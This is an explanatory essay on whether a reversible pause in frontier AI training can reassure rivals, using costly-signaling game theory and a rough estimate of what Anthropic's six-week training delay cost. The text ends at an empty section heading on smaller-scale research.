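# Whether an easily reversible pause in AI development can reassure rival states and firms

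## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or delay in training, using or releasing the most capable AI systems, by a company or state that keeps the means to resume. Its direct purpose is to gain time, for instance to test a model or fix a security weakness. It might also show rivals that the developer does not intend to get ahead and use the advantage against them, and rivals who believed this would have less reason to hurry. International relations scholars call this reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one will not exploit it. They developed the best-known theory of such messages for the opposite task, convincing a rival that one will fight, so the theory needs some adjustment before it applies to a pause.

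A pause also leaves developers able to resume. A company that stops a training run still owns the chips, the code and the half-trained model, and still employs the people who know how to carry on, whereas a state that cuts up a missile has one fewer. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a freeze requires each party to give up an advantage today on faith that its rivals are doing the same. If developers cannot show one another that their work is harmless, Brundage expects in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that they will cut more corners on safety, for fear that a foreign military or company will otherwise overtake them.

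### What stops in a pause

Frontier training is the computation that produces the most capable models of the day. A developer runs a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model. Restart time is the time from a decision to resume until the developer is where it would have been without the pause. That can take much longer than restarting the chips. After a two-month pause, the chips may be running again within a day, but the developer is still two months behind its plan, minus any time saved by research done during the pause.

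People use the word "pause" for several different acts. In the mildest, a developer postpones one large training run and carries on with the rest of its work. Halting all frontier training goes further, but still leaves the chips free for serving customers or running small experiments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

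In a hold on release, the developer has finished training a model but keeps it from the public. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of its skill at cyberattack. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners. Such a hold does little to reassure a rival that fears the capability itself, because the developer already has it. Switching the chips off altogether is the most drastic kind of pause, because it stops both the developer's research and its income.

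An observer can infer a developer's intentions from a stop only if the developer chose it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the directive within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts the episode as one of several reversals. Because Anthropic was obeying an order, a competitor could learn something about Washington from the suspension but very little about Anthropic.

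### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant who will stay for five years. One applicant plans to stay that long and another plans to leave after six months, but the landlord cannot tell which is which. Game theorists call this hidden difference the applicant's type. Both applicants promise to stay, and the promise is cheap talk because either can make it without giving anything up.

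Now the landlord asks for a non-refundable fee of $3,000, which comes to $50 a month over five years or $500 a month over six months. If the flat is worth an extra $200 a month to each applicant, only the one who means to stay will pay. Paying the fee is then a costly signal, an act whose cost makes it less attractive to a sender who does not mean it. When only one type of sender finds the signal worth sending, the result is called separation. At $100 both applicants would pay and at $30,000 neither would, so the landlord could not tell them apart. A large expense therefore shows sincerity only if it is worth paying for an honest sender and not for a dishonest one.

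In AI development, the two types are a restrained type, which would keep to mutual restraint, and an exploiting type, which would use a rival's restraint to get ahead. A pause distinguishes them only if the exploiting type would not have paused. A developer of either type would stop training to close a dangerous security hole, so a competitor would learn little about the developer's type from such a pause, even an expensive one.

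### From two mechanisms to four

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways state leaders can make their signals costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they fail to follow through. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political damage to a leader whose public sees him break his word.

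*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes the definitions from Fearon's article, which concern threats. Sunk-cost signals are costly to send but "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". A hand-tying signal makes the sender worse off if it backs down when challenged, but has no cost if no challenger appears. For a promise of restraint, "backing down" means breaking the promise and seizing the advantage. A sunk cost still leaves the later temptation to do this unchanged, so a rival can draw conclusions only from the sender's willingness to bear that cost, whereas tied hands reduce the temptation.

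In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon noted that the absence of bluffing does not fit every historical case. Slantchev objected that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once, and that some of Fearon's main results, including the one about bluffing, no longer hold when the model includes both effects. Reiter (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, arguing from Cold War crises that states hardly ever tie their hands. They prefer to keep a way out because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. If Reiter is right, governments will usually offer reversible restraint rather than the binding commitments that Fearon's model favors.

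Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its size depends on what the sender does afterwards. Each property has two possible values, which gives four combinations, and the literature had named only two of them. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from arms control |
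|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | A state destroys missiles and never recovers what it spent on them |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: keeping the promise recovers part of it | A state ships its enriched uranium abroad and gets it back as reactor fuel, batch by batch, while it refrains from enriching more |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A state shuts down a plutonium reactor and faces decades of bills for guarding the spent fuel |
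| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only breaking the promise triggers it | Iran accepts in 2015 that UN sanctions will return if it breaks the nuclear deal |

The Iranian case is an unusually clear example of a penalty that did not depend on anyone finding the will to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that once a party to the deal reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions returned after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

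Most real signals work in more than one way. Destroying a missile wastes money and also removes a weapon. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. The special facilities cost $384 million in total to build, while Quek estimates the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year, so the upkeep still to be paid can soon exceed what was already spent on construction.

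Two details in Quek's account matter for AI. First, Quek introduces reducible costs as costs that make a threat less harmful for the sender to carry out. For example, a government that has built bomb shelters will lose fewer people if it fights. In Quek's experiments, these were also the only kind of cost that improved credibility even when small. To reassure a rival, however, a sender needs a cost that it recovers by holding back. Second, a sender can't escape some installment costs, such as when dismantling something would cost more than keeping it. But if the sender might stop paying, the signal itself relies on a promise to keep paying, which needs tied hands to back it up.

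### The theory reaches AI policy

The idea entered the debate on AI policy mainly through *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had applied signaling theory to AI developers some months earlier. The CSET brief applied all four mechanisms to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, test facilities and licensing requirements as sunk costs, long-running verification and the tracking of chips in data centers as installment costs, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost.

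The brief defines costly signals generally as acts that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down or fails to make good. This definition fits tied hands but not the sunk and installment costs on the brief's own list, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. A reader who starts from this definition will look for penalties and overlook those costs.

One of the brief's three case studies deals with companies and discusses something close to a pause: Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a product of similar ability. The brief classes the lost revenue as an installment cost. This seems right for the months Anthropic had already waited, but more doubtful for the months still ahead, because Anthropic could have stopped paying that cost at any time by releasing Claude. The brief also warns that companies and governments may assess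 such costs differently. A firm may treat a late launch as ordinary prudence, and a foreign ministry may then read more or less into it than the firm intended.

### Present intentions and later temptation

A rival watching a pause may not know what the other side wants now, which is a problem of information. Or it may accept that the other side is sincere today but doubt that the promise will still be worth keeping in two years, which is the commitment problem. The distinction goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which traced wars between rational governments partly to private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and partly to bargains that one side could not be trusted to uphold.

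Better information does not solve a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes the problem worse. First, governments and their aims change, so even an accurate understanding of today's leaders may reveal little about their successors. Second, AI might change the balance of power. If a state gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against every rival and to keep doing so, today's penalties for breaking a promise might be trivial to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* likewise concludes that nobody could hold such a state to treaties it had signed before. Patell and Guest stress that it is uncertain whether AI can confer such an advantage, but a rival that thinks it possible already has reason to doubt the promise.

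A small model by Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, shows how the two problems interact. A state decides whether to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization, a partner decides whether to cooperate with that state, and the state then keeps or breaks its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the promise is worth 10 to any state that joins, minus a penalty of 4 imposed by the institution, which leaves 6. Keeping the promise is worth 8 to a reliable state, so it does, but only 5 to an unreliable state, which therefore breaks it.

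If joining is free, both reliable and unreliable states join, and the partner can't tell which kind it faces. It should cooperate only if the probability that the newcomer is reliable exceeds d/(b + d), where b is the partner's gain from honest cooperation and d its loss from betrayal. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 9, the partner would have to be more than 75% sure. An entry fee between 6 and 8 removes this uncertainty because it exceeds what an unreliable state could gain by cheating. If the fee is below 6, an unreliable state can still benefit from bluffing, and if it is above 8, even reliable states stay away.

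The fee distinguishes reliable states from unreliable ones only because there is also a penalty for cheating. Without the penalty, cheating would be worth 10, more than honest cooperation is worth to anyone, so an unreliable state would pay any fee that a reliable one would. Patell and Guest reach this result for a state that is certain to gain a decisive advantage through AI. A state that plans to exploit its rivals has the most to gain from being believed, so it will match any sunk cost that a trustworthy state would accept, then wait for its chance. Patell and Guest consider such certainty about the advantage unrealistic, and think reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure of both America's prospects and its intentions.

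Tied hands work differently in their model, by penalizing exploitation. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting a rival, even an exploiting type prefers to keep the promise. Both types then keep it, so the rival is safe without knowing which type it faces.

An irreversible act is the extreme case of this. Patell and Guest call it a foreclosure guarantee, in which the sender removes its own ability to exploit the rival, so its later wishes no longer matter. This solves the commitment problem, at least for the capability that is gone, but it can be worthless as evidence of present intentions. If a state scraps missiles it was about to retire, its rival learns nothing about its intentions, because the missiles were of no further use and an exploiting state would have scrapped them too. Scrapping its newest missiles does tell the rival something, because an exploiting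 state would lose more by doing so. It would give up the attack it was planning, while a restrained state would give up weapons it did not intend to use in that way.

### Where a pause fits

A pause by definition rules out nothing, so a rival can learn from it only through its cost. A developer whose chips stand idle loses computing time each day that it has already paid for and cannot recover. The time already lost is a sunk cost. Future losses resemble an installment cost, except that the developer can stop them by ending the pause. An easily reversible pause has therefore cost the developer almost nothing when it is announced, however long the developer says it will last, but after three months the developer has lost three months of computing time.

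A developer with a choice would probably not leave its chips idle during a pause. It can use them to serve customers, which offsets part of the lost revenue. It can also run small experiments that make the next large run more efficient, and so may end the pause in a better position than it began. The remaining cost depends on prices and engineering, and if it falls to zero, the pause is cheap talk. Outsiders might not be able to tell such a pause from a costly one. If the developer holds back a release, it loses sales, but its chips may be as busy as ever, possibly on the next model.

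The developer can also tie its hands by signing a contract to pay a large sum if it restarts before an agreed date, or create a reducible cost by handing over its chips as a deposit. Patell and Guest sketch such a deposit for the US government, which would house many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. It could also block training during a pause and restore full access at the end.

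Patell and Guest see weaknesses in the scheme. A state that has already gained a great deal from AI might accept the loss of the chips or take them back by force. With any deposit that has a return date, the owner can also wait until it gets its property back and then break the promise.

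## How much must a pause cost before it tells a rival anything?

### Why a promise is harder to prove than a threat

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, concludes from three differences between threats and reassurance that states generally find it harder to reassure than to threaten. One difference is that a government that intends to fight for an island can commit itself without giving anything up, by publicly staking its reputation on the threat. Peaceful intentions can rarely be proved without a sacrifice. A government can cut its army, pass up an easy conquest or buy only defensive weapons, but each of these leaves it weaker if someone else attacks.

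The expense of a pause matters because it limits how far states and firms that sincerely want to reassure a rival will go. If a peaceful state can make only a small gesture, a hostile state can copy it. Governments also get some return on what they spend on threats, since troops sent to a disputed border will be useful if war comes, but a company gets no such return from leaving its chips idle. Public commitments also help less with reassurance than with threats. Voters who would punish a president for backing down from a threat may not mind if he breaks a promise to a rival, particularly if their own country gains by it.

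Yoder's second difference concerns states that are growing stronger. Their threats become more believable with time because they will only become more willing to fight, but their promises become less believable. A weak state has to cooperate whatever its intentions, and a hostile one has an extra reason to behave well until it is strong. In the early 2000s, China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Yoder argues that American observers could conclude little from this, because a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. Rivals have the same reason to doubt the promises of a developer that expects its next models to make it far more powerful.

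The remaining difference is that a rival may not know the motive behind an action. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect national pride, which hardly threatens Washington, or a wish to control trade routes, which does. A state with hostile aims will offer the harmless explanation. A pause is a friendly act, but it can also have several explanations. A developer may have stopped because it was short of chips or feared a new law, and its rival wants to know whether it would also stop if that meant falling behind.

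### Kydd's model of trust

Yoder allows that reassurance is possible, and the best-known model of it is fairly optimistic. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd used the model to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

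In the model, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and then choose again in a second round after seeing what the other did. Neither knows the other's type. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the payoffs in small numbers:

| Player's type | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
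| Restrained | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exploiting | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Both types lose equally when the other side takes advantage of them. When the other side cooperates, the restrained type would rather cooperate in return, while the exploiting type would rather take advantage.

In a single round, an exploiting player would never cooperate, and a restrained player would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to be restrained. If that probability is only 25%, the players can still build trust over two rounds, with every payoff scaled down in the first. When the first-round payoffs are three quarters of those in the second, a restrained player expects about 0.31 over both rounds from cooperating at the start and about 0.19 from refusing. An exploiting player expects about 0.13 from cooperating and 0.38 from refusing, so it refuses, which reveals that it is an exploiting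 player.

The first round's stakes can be too small or too large to separate the two types of player. At a quarter of the full stakes, the exploiting player would cooperate too, because it would lose little and could then take advantage of its partner when more was at stake. At one and a half times the full stakes, even the restrained player would refuse to cooperate. With these payoffs, the first round separates the types if its stakes are between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second round's, where *t* is the initial probability (below one half) that the other player is restrained. If *t* is 25%, the range is 50% to 100% of the second round's stakes.

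Offensive realists, who hold that states must always assume the worst about one another, doubt that the real world often provides a signal large enough to be believed but safe enough to send. They call this a "Goldilocks problem". According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd replies that some suitable range exists for states "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The formula confirms this, but the range becomes narrow when mistrust is high. If the players think each other only 10% likely to be restrained, the first round must account for between 20% and 25% of the full stakes. Two governments that distrusted each other this much would need to agree on what the stakes were and judge them very exactly.

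### How long a pause has to last

A developer can adjust the strength of its signal by changing how long it pauses. Let *B* be what the developer gains if its rival believes it is restrained, and let *c* be what each month of the pause costs. The developer will pause for at most *B*/*c* months, because a longer pause would cost more than it gains. The pause therefore distinguishes a restrained developer from an exploiting one only if it lasts longer than the exploiting developer's limit and no longer than the restrained developer's.

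As an invented example, let *B* be 6 and *c* be 1 for the restrained type, so its limit is six months. The exploiting type has more to gain from trust, because its rivals would leave it free to get ahead, so let its *B* be 8. But it also loses more from each month's delay, because it was counting on the advantage, so let its *c* be 2, which makes its limit four months. Neither type would accept a pause of seven months. Both would accept three months, so a rival would learn nothing from a pause that short. Only the restrained type would accept five months, so a pause of that length would show the rival that the developer is restrained.

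The theory of gifts contains the same idea. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* describes a model by the economist Camerer in which people exchange gifts before deciding whether to become partners. Good partners give a threshold gift to reveal themselves, while bad partners give nothing.

Now suppose the exploiting type finds a profitable use for its idle chips, so that a month's pause costs it 1 instead of 2. Its limit rises to eight months, two months longer than the restrained type's, so it will match any pause the restrained type would accept. Even a very long pause would not be good evidence of restraint, because only an exploiting developer would find a seven-month pause worthwhile.

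It matters, though, who profits from the chips and by how much:

| Invented case | Restrained type's limit | Exploiting type's limit | Pauses that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stand idle | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 months | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 months | Over 4 and up to 6 months |
| Only the exploiting type profits, by 1 a month | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 months | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 months | None |
| Both types profit, by 0.5 a month | 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months | 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.3 months | Over 5.3 and up to 12 months |

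In the last case, the pause is cheaper for everyone and works better as a signal, although it has to last longer. Selling computing time to customers might resemble this case, because the income is worth about the same to either type of developer. Research that speeds up the next training run is more likely to resemble the middle case, because it is worth most to a developer that wants to get ahead. A rival should therefore consider how the developer is using its chips as well as whether it is losing money.

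The calculation also leaves out any time that the developer would have spent paused anyway. Suppose a developer of either type needs three months to repair a security flaw. It loses nothing by pausing for those three months, so only the months after that can reassure its rival. With the original numbers, the pause must then last between seven and nine months in total. If the rival can't tell how long the repairs take, it doesn't know which months to count.

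### When a pause separates the types only partly

No rival knows *B* and *c* exactly, and both will vary among developers of the same type. Some restrained developers will be too short of money to pause for five months, and some exploiting ones will be patient enough to do it. A pause can still be informative as long as restrained developers are more likely than exploiting ones to make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives how much a pause should change the rival's estimate that the developer is restrained.

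Suppose the rival is 40% confident that the developer is restrained. It thinks that 80% of restrained developers would pause for five months in this position, and 30% of exploiting ones. Out of 100 such developers, 32 of the 40 restrained ones would pause, and 18 of the 60 exploiting ones. Since 32 of those 50 pauses come from restrained developers, a pause should raise the rival's confidence from 40% to 64%. If the developer doesn't pause, confidence should fall to 16%, because only 8 of the 50 that carry on are restrained.

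How much the rival's confidence changes depends on the ratio of 80% to 30%. If the rival decided that exploiting developers were just as likely to pause, its confidence would stay at 40%, however much the pause had cost.

### If AI promises dominance

Patell and Guest have a reason to expect this ratio to be close to one. In their model, a state sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds back, the first state gains a decisive advantage through AI and chooses whether to exploit it.

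A restrained state will accept a sunk cost up to the losses it would suffer in the war it avoids. An exploiting state will accept that much plus what it hopes to gain from dominance. If the war would cause losses of 10 and dominance is worth 90, the restrained state will accept at most 10 and the exploiting state at most 100, so any sunk cost that deters the exploiting state also deters the restrained one. In the earlier formula, the exploiting state has a much larger *B*, while *c* is the same for both.

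Patell and Guest trace this to what they call the power shift problem. The signal has to show rivals how the sender will behave once AI has made it much stronger, but the sender's behavior under today's constraints may be a poor guide to that.

Their argument needs some changes before it applies to a pause. They study a promise by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it obtains AI that would let it do so, and they deliberately leave aside the option of not building such AI. In their model, the signal also does not affect whether the state reaches dominance. A pause does if rivals keep working, because the developer gives up some of its lead. Each month of the pause should therefore set back the exploiting type more than the restrained type.

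Whether this is enough depends on what would happen to an exploiting developer that did not pause. In another invented case, dominance is worth 100 to the exploiting type and nothing extra to the restrained type. A developer that never pauses has a 60% chance of dominance if its rivals trust it, and a 40% chance if they distrust it and work against it. Each month of pause lowers the chance by 5 percentage points and loses either type business worth 1. Avoiding rivals' opposition is worth a further 6 to either type.

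The exploiting type then gains 26 from being trusted, of which 20 comes from its better odds of dominance. It loses 6 for each month it pauses, so it will pause for only a little more than four months. The restrained type will pause for up to six, so a five-month pause separates them. If dominance were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the exploiting type's limit would still be about four months, because the larger prize raises both its gain from being trusted and its loss from each month of delay. A huge prize alone therefore does not make the objection hold for a pause.

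The result changes if distrustful rivals could stop the developer altogether, for instance by a preventive attack. Without their trust, its chance of dominance would be zero. Trust is then worth 66 to the exploiting type, which will pause for up to 11 months to get it, while the restrained type will still pause for only six. This matches Patell and Guest's result, even though pausing now shortens the exploiting developer's lead.

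A pause is thus better evidence when it comes from a developer that had a good chance of winning without anyone's trust. This agrees with Yoder's report that, in several models of reassurance, the greediest states pursue their aims at once without trying to reassure anyone.

A pause can reassure a rival only if it shrinks the developer's lead. If the rival stops training at the same time, neither side falls behind, and a developer that would exploit its lead loses little more than business. The same problem arises if the developer uses the pause for research that preserves its lead. Yoder similarly argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favors the other side.

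A restrained developer may also fear falling behind, since it cannot be sure its rival is restrained. If this fear adds a cost of 1 a month for both types in the five-month example, the restrained type's limit drops from six months to three, while the exploiting type's falls only to about 3.7. The pause no longer separates them, even though each month still costs the exploiting type far more. A developer with a secure lead can sustain a longer pause than one whose rival is close behind, so it has a better chance of proving its restraint.

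A pause can make a rival safer even if it gives the rival no evidence about whether the developer is hostile. In this example, the developer's chance of dominance falls from 60% to 30% over six months, and restarting the chips does not reverse that. A rival that still thinks the developer is probably hostile therefore has less to fear from it.

### If intentions change later

Patell and Guest's other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become an exploitative one. Nobody in government has experienced the power that dominance would bring, so rivals may assume that it will corrupt whoever holds it.

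In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the probability of such a change is no greater than its loss from the war divided by its loss from being exploited. If these losses are 20 and 100, the rival will accept a risk of 20%. Suppose the rival is certain that today's government is restrained but sees a 5% chance each year that this will change. The total risk passes 20% in the fifth year.

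A longer pause does not remove this risk, because the months already spent pausing show only what the present leaders were willing to give up. That evidence also goes out of date. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help by providing fresh evidence, and a pause that the developer keeps choosing to extend might do the same.

### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint might still work, because a real rival is unsure of America's prospects and intentions. The rival may also expect any decisive advantage to be temporary, so the promise would only have to last until the rival caught up. The signal may then only need to reduce the rival's fear enough to keep it from acting.

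In the earlier example, the five-month pause reduced the rival's estimate that the developer was exploiting from 60% to 36%. If the rival is sure that the developer will gain a decisive advantage, both figures are above the 20% risk it will accept, so even a pause this informative would not change its decision. But if the rival sees only a 50% chance of such an advantage, the pause lowers its risk of being exploited from 30% to 18%, and it no longer has a reason to attack.

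This works much better for preventing a war than for preventing a race. War is expensive, so a state will accept considerable risk before starting one, but speeding up an AI program might cost a rival very little. If speeding up costs 2 and would avert a loss of 100, the rival will do it whenever the risk is above 2%, so a fall from 30% to 18% makes no difference. If the program also brings in money, even certainty about the developer's good intentions might not slow the rival down. A company or state that pauses in the hope that others will follow must therefore be far more convincing than one that only wants to avoid an attack.

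The rival can learn from a shorter pause if it hedges, which means keeping up some opposition whatever the developer does. According to Yoder, hedging discourages hostile states from pretending, because they can no longer escape opposition altogether. In the example with the 60% and 40% chances, suppose the rival always continues its own research at a moderate pace. Trust then raises the exploiting developer's chance of dominance only to 50%, and the opposition that either type avoids is worth 5 instead of 6. The exploiting type's limit drops from more than four months to two and a half, while the restrained type's drops only from six to five. A three-month pause can now tell the rival what would otherwise have taken five months to learn. But hedging also gives the developer less reason to pause at all.

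### Whether words can do some of the work

Since every month of a pause is expensive, a developer would prefer to simply tell rivals its intentions. Game theorists long doubted that adversaries could learn much from such cheap talk, but *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) describes a case in which they did. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Otto von Bismarck's government replied, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had moved no troops and made no public commitment, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria-Hungary.

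Trager's explanation is that the message was risky for Germany because Russia, if it believed the message, might have turned to France, Germany's worst enemy at the time. A German government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have taken that risk, so Russia could infer that this one cared a good deal. The message was still costless in the technical sense, because sending it did not change what either side would gain or lose from any later action, and Germany had reason to be honest only because of how Russia might respond.

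Trager compares this to a job applicant telling an airline how many hours he has flown. He may be tempted to exaggerate if the better-paid job is in an office, but he has a good reason to tell the truth if it is in the cockpit.

The mechanism makes threats easier to believe than promises of restraint. If a rival believes a threat, it will arm itself or look for allies, so a state has reason not to threaten lightly. But a promise of restraint leads a rival who believes it to relax, which a developer would like whether it planned to show restraint or to exploit the rival. By Trager's reasoning, a competitor should find it easier to believe a laboratory that announces it will race ahead whatever the others do than one that says it is pausing out of goodwill.

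In another article, *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) finds that costless statements reveal nothing in his bargaining model if only one issue is under negotiation, but can do so with two or more. A state that admits it cares less about one issue weakens its position on that issue, so the other side can take the admission seriously. Yoder accepts this for adversaries who already know that they disagree. But in reassurance, a hostile state wants to hide which issues matter to it, so its statements about priorities reveal less. The United States and China might thus learn something from each other's statements while bargaining over the terms of a pause, such as whether it covers military or commercial models, but neither would learn much about whether the other planned to cheat.

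A bare promise can sometimes reassure a rival if businesses act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers firms under strong competitive pressure that make expensive changes because leaders have promised to cooperate. If a leader intends to cheat, those changes will turn out to be useless, so the leader has reason not to mislead the firms. A leader who intends to cooperate can therefore reveal this just by saying so.

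An announced pause might have a similar effect. If a developer said it would not train new models for a year, its suppliers might promise their chips to other customers. A developer that secretly planned to restart after three months would then have to buy the capacity back, probably at a higher price, while one that meant to wait the full year would not. But suppliers would be unlikely to change their contracts for a pause of a few weeks, or for one the developer reserved the right to end at any time.

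## What does halting AI training cost, and how quickly can it restart?

In the examples so far, the developer lost one or two invented units for each month of a pause. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate in dollars. They appeared in October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a firm files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic also delayed the start of one training run from November to January, which is at least six weeks, and the calculations below use six weeks.

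### What a paused developer keeps

A paused developer keeps its chips, partly because it has to pay for them anyway. Reuters reported from an earlier, confidential prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That comes to roughly $414 billion. Such contracts make a pause expensive, but they also ensure that the capacity is available for a restart. The power supply stays too, since the grid upgrades that Anthropic has promised to fund for its data centers remain in place when a training run stops.

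The developer also keeps its data, its code and its models' weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Storing these costs little compared with the chips. The developer can resume an interrupted run from the last saved copy. Pausing before a run begins, as in Anthropic's case, only delays the start.

Most staff will probably stay through a short pause, though not always in the same jobs. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving technical staff into work on safeguards, and some of them would have to move back before research returned to full speed. People who joined to build the most capable models might leave during a long halt. But a pause could also attract staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,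 writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

### Sales lost later

Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. A developer that pauses can still sell and improve the models it has already trained, so it loses sales only some months later, when the delayed model would have been on the market. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and two more models on 9 November.

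Those later sales could be worth a lot. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. If a company growing steadily at that rate falls six weeks behind schedule, its revenue at any given time is about a quarter lower than it would have been. At Anthropic's sales in spring 2026, that would be about $1 billion a month. This is an upper limit, because only part of the growth came from new models. Growth also slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

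Customers may also leave for good. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic's computing commitments run for years. A six-week pause should therefore hurt much less than a year-long one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. At the time of that estimate, Anthropic's sales were running at about $46 billion a year. It needs rapid growth to pay for the chips it has already ordered, and a long pause would put that growth at risk.

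Investors do not seem to have worried about the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei wrote about it, according to WPXI, an American television station. The rise is weak evidence, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and, according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### If the chips stand idle

Suppose a developer buys a training cluster for $10 billion and expects it to last five years, the length of Anthropic's equipment leases for Google's TPU chips. If the cluster loses value evenly, it loses $167 million a month, or $230 million in six weeks. Chips may lose value faster when they are new, because better ones keep arriving. If the cluster's price fell by 30% in the first year, the loss would average $250 million a month.

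The price of that cluster is invented, but Anthropic's total computing bill is public, and it was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, which is about $990 million a month. If all of that capacity had stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would have paid about $1.4 billion for computing it didn't use. It could have afforded this, since Mowshowitz puts its funds in October at $131 billion, and the share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

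The $1.4 billion estimate could be too high, because delaying one run would idle only some of these chips, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between training and research. It could also be too low, because Anthropic's total bill had almost quadrupled in a year, and by November the company was probably paying more per month than in the spring. The bill also differs from depreciation, since it covers whatever suppliers charge, which is likely to include electricity, buildings and their profit.

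The pause does not cause this expense either, because the chips would have aged and the rent would have come due anyway. The developer instead loses the work the chips would have done, which it presumably expected to be worth more than the rent. The rent is therefore a low estimate of the loss.

Idle chips are the easiest to return to training because nobody else is using them, but the developer still restarts about six weeks behind schedule.

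### If the chips serve customers

Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on computing for customers and took in $16.29 billion in sales, or about $6.80 for every dollar spent. At that rate, moving about one seventh of its research capacity to customers would bring in enough sales to cover the cost of all its research computing.

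New customers might pay less than current ones, and Anthropic does not disclose how much demand it leaves unmet. After paying sales partners, marketing costs and the cost of serving customers, it keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Even so, a developer in this position could earn more over six weeks by pausing its training than by continuing. It would lose revenue later if rivals released better models and its customers moved to them.

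Restarting training is harder if the developer has moved its chips to serving customers than if it has left them idle. Anthropic uses one shared pool of computing for all purposes, so moving chips back to training should not be a major technical problem. But the developer would have to slow down its service or turn away customers it had just won. It might prefer to wait for new chips, which would delay training longer than necessary.

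### If the chips go to smaller-scale research

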